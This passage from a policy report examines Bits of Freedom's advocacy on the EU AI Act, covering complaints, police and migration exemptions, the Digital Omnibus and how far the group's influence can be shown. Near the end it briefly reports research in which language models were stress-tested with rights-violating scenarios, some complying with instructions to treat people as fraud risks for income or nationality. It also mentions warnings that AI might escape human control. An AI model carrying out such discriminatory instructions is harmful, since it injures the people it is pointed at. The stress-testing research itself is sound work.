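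The right to complain is open to more people but gives them less, because the authority must take a complaint into account in its supervision but the Act does not oblige it to decide the complainant's case. Bits of Freedom had already seen a similar problem in the Netherlands. In early 2023 the Dutch data protection authority took on the role of algorithm supervisor, one of the aims of the election pact, but announced that in that role it would neither handle citizens' complaints nor enforce rules. "If citizens cannot turn to the supervisor, who is the supervisor for?" Bits of Freedom asked.

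The coalition had asked for public-interest organisations to have the right to represent affected people and to lodge complaints of their own. According to Social Europe, the Parliament rejected complaints by such organisations, and the coalition's analysis of the final law lists both rights as missing. Bits of Freedom can probably file a complaint itself, however, because Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain about a breach of the Act, and a foundation or association is a legal person. That wording came from the Council's side, where the Netherlands had requested it. The Act gives Bits of Freedom no general right to act on behalf of an affected person. Although it allows certain organisations to bring collective actions for consumers, these are directed at companies and would not help someone in a dispute with the tax office.

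The College voor de Rechten van de Mens can also help, as one of the Dutch authorities that may request documents about high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights. Since the 2026 amendments, it must make requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority, although it keeps any powers that other laws give it.

### Police, migration and national security

The duties are weakest for the authorities that can arrest, detain or deport people. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities must register their high-risk systems, but they submit less information, and only the Commission and certain supervisors can see their part of the database. The public therefore cannot use the register to check whether a police force has a particular system or to read a summary of its impact assessment. When informing people affected by these systems, the police follow an older data protection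 directive, which allows countries to delay or withhold information.

In September 2023 Bits of Freedom signed Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a statement with 115 signatories, including individual academics. The signatories wanted police and migration authorities to register in the public database like everyone else, including for tests in real conditions, and to be subject to equally strong human oversight. The adopted law met none of these demands in full. Tests by these authorities are registered in a non-public section of the database, and EU or national law can exempt them from the rule that two people must verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

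The governments wanted secrecy because publication could reveal "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. That is a good reason to hide which signals a fraud model looks for or when a camera will be running, but a much weaker reason to hide that a police force owns face recognition software. A public entry listing only the type of system and its general purpose would have given suspects little help. The closed register is still better than none, because supervisors can consult it.

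Police had also lobbied for this result. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* (April 2025) quotes an internal document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up. According to the document, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems. This claim comes from the group's own side, but the final law does contain such exceptions.

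The national security exclusion goes further because it removes systems from the Act altogether. The European Commission had excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council added national security, and the September signatories asked negotiators to reject the addition. Article 2(3) now excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private companies. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens notes that even the Act's bans do not apply to these systems.

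Governments could point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. AlgorithmWatch replied that this does not justify a blanket exemption, and that the case law of the EU's Court of Justice requires a government to justify each exception. The Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for national security, so if an intelligence service lends its face recognition software to the police for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies to that use. But outsiders can hardly check the purpose of a secret system, and the coalition saw no clear national procedure for testing a government's claim.

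On migration, Bits of Freedom and the other signatories had three main demands about the Act's scope. They wanted it to cover AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts about people and objects. They wanted the high-risk list to include handheld biometric scanners and border surveillance with drones or thermal cameras. They also wanted the list to include systems that forecast migration, which governments could use to stop people before they reach a border.

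AI components in the databases need not comply until 31 December 2030 if they are in use before 2 August 2027. The bans apply earlier, so Statewatch overstated the delay when it called this a total exemption until 2030. The delay is also an improvement on the proposal, which exempted existing components indefinitely unless a change in the underlying law significantly altered their design or purpose. The high-risk list leaves out forecasting tools, as the coalition notes in its analysis. The coalition says the list also leaves out fingerprint scanners and other close-range biometric identification, but it does include border and asylum systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, apart from checks of travel documents. This seems to cover at least some scanners and surveillance cameras.

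Other groups did more of the specialised work on migration. Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* presents an open letter of December 2022 that already asked for the databases to come under the Act. After the Parliament's final vote in March 2024, the Protect Not Surveil coalition, which included EDRi, Access Now and Statewatch, published *A dangerous precedent* (2024). It objected to the secret register, the 2030 date and the failure to ban emotion recognition at borders. Bits of Freedom is not among the coalition's listed members, but the joint analysis to which Benaissa contributed three weeks later makes many of the same points.

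### A parent wrongly flagged for fraud

In its April 2022 letter, Bits of Freedom cited the childcare benefits scandal as an example of how much an unchecked outcome can affect someone's life. Over many years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of small errors, and demanded large sums back. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A self-learning model that helped select applications for checks gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who reviewed the selected applications were not told why the model had chosen them.

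Suppose such a model flags a mother, an official finds a missing signature in her file, and the tax authority stops her benefit and reclaims €20,000.

Under the 2021 proposal the model would have been high-risk, because the list included systems that decide on public benefits. Its provider would have had to examine the data for bias, which might have exposed the use of nationality before anyone was harmed. But nobody would have had to tell the mother about the model or explain its role. If the tax authority had bought the model from a company, the public register would have listed it but not shown that the tax authority used it. The mother could have requested her personal data under the GDPR and appealed against the decision under Dutch law, perhaps without learning that software had singled her out.

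Under the final law, the tax authority must assess the model's effect on rights before using it, and register that use with a summary of the assessment. The register's closed police section should not apply, because the Act treats a tax authority's administrative work as separate from law enforcement. The authority must tell the mother that it uses a high-risk system. She can ask what role the system played in the decision and the main reasons for the decision, and she can complain to the supervisor.

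The tax authority might argue that the model only selected her file for a check, and that an official stopped the benefit because of the signature. Courts will have to decide whether a decision that follows from such a selection is "on the basis of" the system's output. If it is not, she has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and the nationality criterion could stay hidden from her. If it is, she can use the explanation in her appeal, which is still how she would get the money back. The supervisor can act against the system but cannot cancel her debt. The Act also does not change the strict repayment rules that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

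She may also have to wait, because the high-risk rules for benefit systems start on 2 December 2027. A public authority that already uses a system by then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before that.

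## The organisation's verdict on the adopted law, and how far its influence can be shown

In mid-2023, after the Parliament's vote but before the trilogue ended, Nadia Benaissa told CIVICUS that Bits of Freedom had made "significant advocacy achievements". She named six and said there was still work to do. At that point the gains existed only in the Parliament's amendments, which were replaced by the text approved in March 2024, according to a footnote in the European Parliament's *Standpunt van het Europees Parlement in eerste lezing* (2024).

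| Achievement listed in mid-2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time biometric identification | Survived for police only, with three exceptions |
| Ban on post biometric identification | Disappeared; later identification is a high-risk use with conditions |
| Better wording of the bans | Survived in part |
| Mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments | Survived for fewer deployers, with no duty to consult outsiders |
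| More rights to transparency, accountability and redress | Survived in part, as notice, a limited explanation and a complaint to a supervisor |
| Mandatory AI database | Survived, but the public cannot see the police and migration section |

Only the ban on post (after-the-fact) biometric identification disappeared altogether. The Parliament's text had included an exception to that ban for police, which the list left out. The trade news site Computable simplified it in the same way at the time, reporting that the Parliament had ruled out both real-time and post identification. The database was a smaller gain than it sounds, since the Commission had already proposed one for providers.

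### From scepticism to a claim of success

On 9 December 2023, the day after the political deal, Bits of Freedom published a post titled "De AI-verordening is er, maar wij zijn sceptisch" (the AI Act is here, but we are sceptical). Its allies reacted similarly. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the same day, acknowledged some gains for fundamental rights but said the Act as a whole had not lived up to its potential.

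A firmer judgement was hardly possible yet. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* (2023), officials still had to work out many of the details. The fund also quoted Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who thought the latest leaked version of the ban on predictive policing was too vague to prohibit any existing system.

By June 2024 the final text was public, and Bits of Freedom sounded more satisfied. In its annual report for 2023, it wrote that citizens' interests had been heard "partly because of our work, and by acting with others". Its first example was stronger bans, including on biometric identification in public space. This is correct for live police use, compared with the 2021 proposal. The report does not mention that the final text lacked the ban on retrospective identification, which Benaissa had counted as an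 achievement a year earlier.

The other example was that "it will not be allowed to target individuals through predictive policing systems". This overstates the law, which bans such predictions only when they rest "solely" on profiling or personal characteristics. Amsterdam's Top400 programme, which Benaissa had described to CIVICUS, shows the difference. It profiled minors and young people to find the 400 most likely to commit offences. The ban would apply if a city used AI to choose the names purely from such profiles, but a city that also relied on police records of actual offences could argue that the ban did not apply. Supporters who read only the annual report would probably think the law banned all such targeting.

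Bits of Freedom's *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* (2025), written a year after the Act entered into force, is more careful. It describes predictive policing, social scoring and biometric identification in public spaces as prohibited "at least in principle", and says there are more exceptions than the organisation would like. This is a fairer account of the law, but it still does not distinguish live identification from searches of recordings.

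### Other verdicts on the same law

Access Now was harsher from the start. Its *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) noted that negotiators from across the political spectrum were declaring victory, but did not share their celebration. Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'* reports that, after the Parliament's final vote, Access Now called the law "littered with concessions to industry lobbying" and said its prohibitions were full of loopholes.

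In its analysis of April 2024, which AlgorithmWatch published and to which Benaissa contributed, the coalition also dwelt on missed opportunities. The annual report came out two months later, and its tone is so different largely because it is based on a different comparison. The coalition compared the law with its own demands, most of which had failed or succeeded only in part. The annual report's reference to "stronger" bans makes sense only in comparison with the Commission's proposal, which was weaker than the final law on most of the points where they differ. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an organisation that reports to donors has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

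The institutions defended the deal as a balance between its stated aims, which Pingen (2023), in *AI Act*, summarises as safe AI systems, respect for fundamental rights, and more investment and innovation. According to Reclaim Your Face, leading members of the Parliament also assured their colleagues that they had ruled out biometric mass surveillance. The general defence has some merit, since the deal added bans on scraping faces and on reading employees' emotions to the 2021 proposal. The assurance about mass surveillance is much harder to accept, because police may still run face recognition on recordings from ordinary cameras.

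DOT Europe (2023), an association representing internet companies, objected that the deal was a "significant departure" from the original idea of regulating AI by risk. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Bits of Freedom, by contrast, had complained in 2021 that the rules covered too little.

Complaints from both sides do not show that the law got the balance right. Much of the disagreement is about how much the high-risk duties cost and how many wrongful decisions they prevent, and nobody can measure either properly until the duties apply.

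### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In its August 2025 post, Bits of Freedom reported that it had joined EDRi in urging the Commission to keep to the original timetable and the adopted text. The Commission had confirmed in July that there would be no delay, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the proposal came when member states were late in appointing supervisors and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

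The lack of published standards is a good reason to postpone some duties, because a provider can hardly plan for a standard it hasn't seen. It is a weaker reason to postpone the duties of deployers, because a city doesn't need a technical standard to tell a benefit claimant that it uses a high-risk system.

In March 2026, Bits of Freedom and the data protection foundation Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland set out their position in *De Digitale Omnibussen zwakken fundamentele Europese rechten af*. The paper advises the Netherlands to reject both this proposal and a parallel one that would change the GDPR. Most of it is about the GDPR. On the AI Act, the two organisations objected that providers would no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged to pose no significant risk, and that sellers of dangerous AI would escape fines for longer. They wrote that delayed enforcement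 would turn a new law into a "paper tiger".

The institutions reached a deal on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) asked the Parliament and the Council to reject it for delaying protections and weakening transparency. In June, EDRi and eight other organisations published a joint analysis, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which describes a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Bits of Freedom is not one of the nine named organisations, so this criticism cannot be attributed to it, though it may agree with much of the analysis.

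The Parliament approved the deal that month. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates their adoption to 8 July and their entry into force to 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses on the Commission's list now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU rules start in August 2028.

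The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes new restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The headline of the Parliament's announcement mentioned the ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the wider deregulation too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo considers the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real".

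### A harsher judgement in 2026

Bits of Freedom's tone had hardened by September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were warning that the technology might escape human control. In its *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), Benaissa wrote that the Act had been developed mainly with the idea that Europe must take part in the AI race with China and America. Three years earlier, she had told CIVICUS that the Act sought a balance between innovation and rights and called it a unique opportunity for Europe.

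She also complained that a law meant to be fully in force that summer would now have to wait until August 2028, partly because of the American tech lobby. The delay is shorter than this suggests, because the Omnibus text from the Council of the European Union gives 2 August 2027 as the original date for the last of the rules. Some systems already in use by public authorities have even longer, until 2030. She further complained that the Act does not cover military AI. That exclusion was already in the Commission's proposal, so it was not something campaigners lost in the negotiations.

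In October, Benaissa used new research to repeat the call for European AI law that adequately protects human rights. Bits of Freedom's *Nieuw onderzoek laat zien* (2026) describes how the research group Aithos gave seven language models eight scenarios that involved human rights violations. In one, which imitated the childcare benefits scandal, the model was told to reclaim money from people and to treat them as fraud risks because of their low income, migration background and dual nationality. No model refused every harmful request. Claude refused 96% and Mistral 11%. An official could therefore probably find a model that would comply, but the results do not show whether the AI Act would stop a government from using it that way. That depends mostly on the deployer's duties and on supervision.

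The organisation is also preparing to work on enforcement. Bits of Freedom's *Vacature* (2026), an advertisement for a policy officer on privacy and AI, asks for someone who knows how authorities implement and enforce the AI Act. The officer will lobby and work with coalitions on strategic court cases.

### How far the influence can be shown

Bits of Freedom claimed only a share of the credit. It had access to lawmakers, since a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives invited its views, and some of its requests appear in the law. The ban on untargeted scraping of faces is the closest match between its requests and the law, because Bits of Freedom asked for it early and in its own name. But the European data protection authorities also objected to scraped databases, so lawmakers could have got the idea from them.

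Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, has a stronger claim than Bits of Freedom to have influenced the ban on predictive policing. Its *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* states that Fair Trials first called for a ban in 2021 and led the campaign with EDRi and more than fifty others. Bits of Freedom at first made this demand only jointly with others. It may well have helped, but the ban is still an odd choice as one of two examples of its influence.

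It is hard to say what would have happened without Bits of Freedom. If it had left the coalition of about 150 organisations, the others could still have sent much the same text to Brussels. Fewer groups were doing this work in The Hague, so its absence would probably have mattered more there. Even there, although the Dutch government's success with the right to complain is documented, there is no documentation that Bits of Freedom's letters prompted the government's request.

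Dutch parliamentary records from the Omnibus period name Bits of Freedom. In a Tweede Kamer document (2025), members of the liberal party D66 mentioned the fierce reactions of Bits of Freedom and two public supervisors, and asked how the cabinet weighed them. In the Senate, two members reported on a 29 April 2026 meeting with Bits of Freedom, its data protection partner and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. These records are independent evidence that politicians listened, but they concern the Act's amendment, not its adoption.

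Even these records do not show who influenced what. In *Verslag van de rapporteurs van de Eerste Kamer*, Fiers and Van de Sanden (2026) attribute a warning about weaker registration to all three organisations in their summary, but only to the Institute in their account of the conversation. The final law kept registration for the exempted systems in a reduced form. The senators' report cannot explain that result, because they adopted it on 18 May, eleven days after the deal in Brussels. Bits of Freedom had objected in writing in March to abolishing registration, but so had others.

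In its March paper, Bits of Freedom praised the Dutch government for taking the same view as its own on the definition of personal data. The paper cannot have caused this agreement, because the government had sent its assessment to the Tweede Kamer three months earlier, on 12 December 2025.

Bits of Freedom itself treats matching texts as evidence of influence when it writes about its opponents. The March paper cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, which found that many of the Omnibus changes correspond to positions of large technology companies. This correspondence is a reason to suspect influence, and those companies have far more money to lobby with. But the correspondence is the same kind of evidence as a match between the scraping ban and the August 2021 paper, and should persuade a reader about as much.

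Better evidence would have to come from the people who received the advice. A researcher could compare the amendments that Bits of Freedom attached to its April 2022 letter with those that members of the European Parliament tabled later. Distinctive wording that appeared first in the annex would be strong evidence of influence, especially if a member or assistant confirmed where it came from. Ministry files could show whether Dutch negotiators' instructions drew on the June 2021 letter. The trilogue would be the hardest stage to trace. VNO-NCW, the Dutch employers' organisation, told the senators that this phase is in practice a "black box" in which negotiators often make large changes without assessing the effects.
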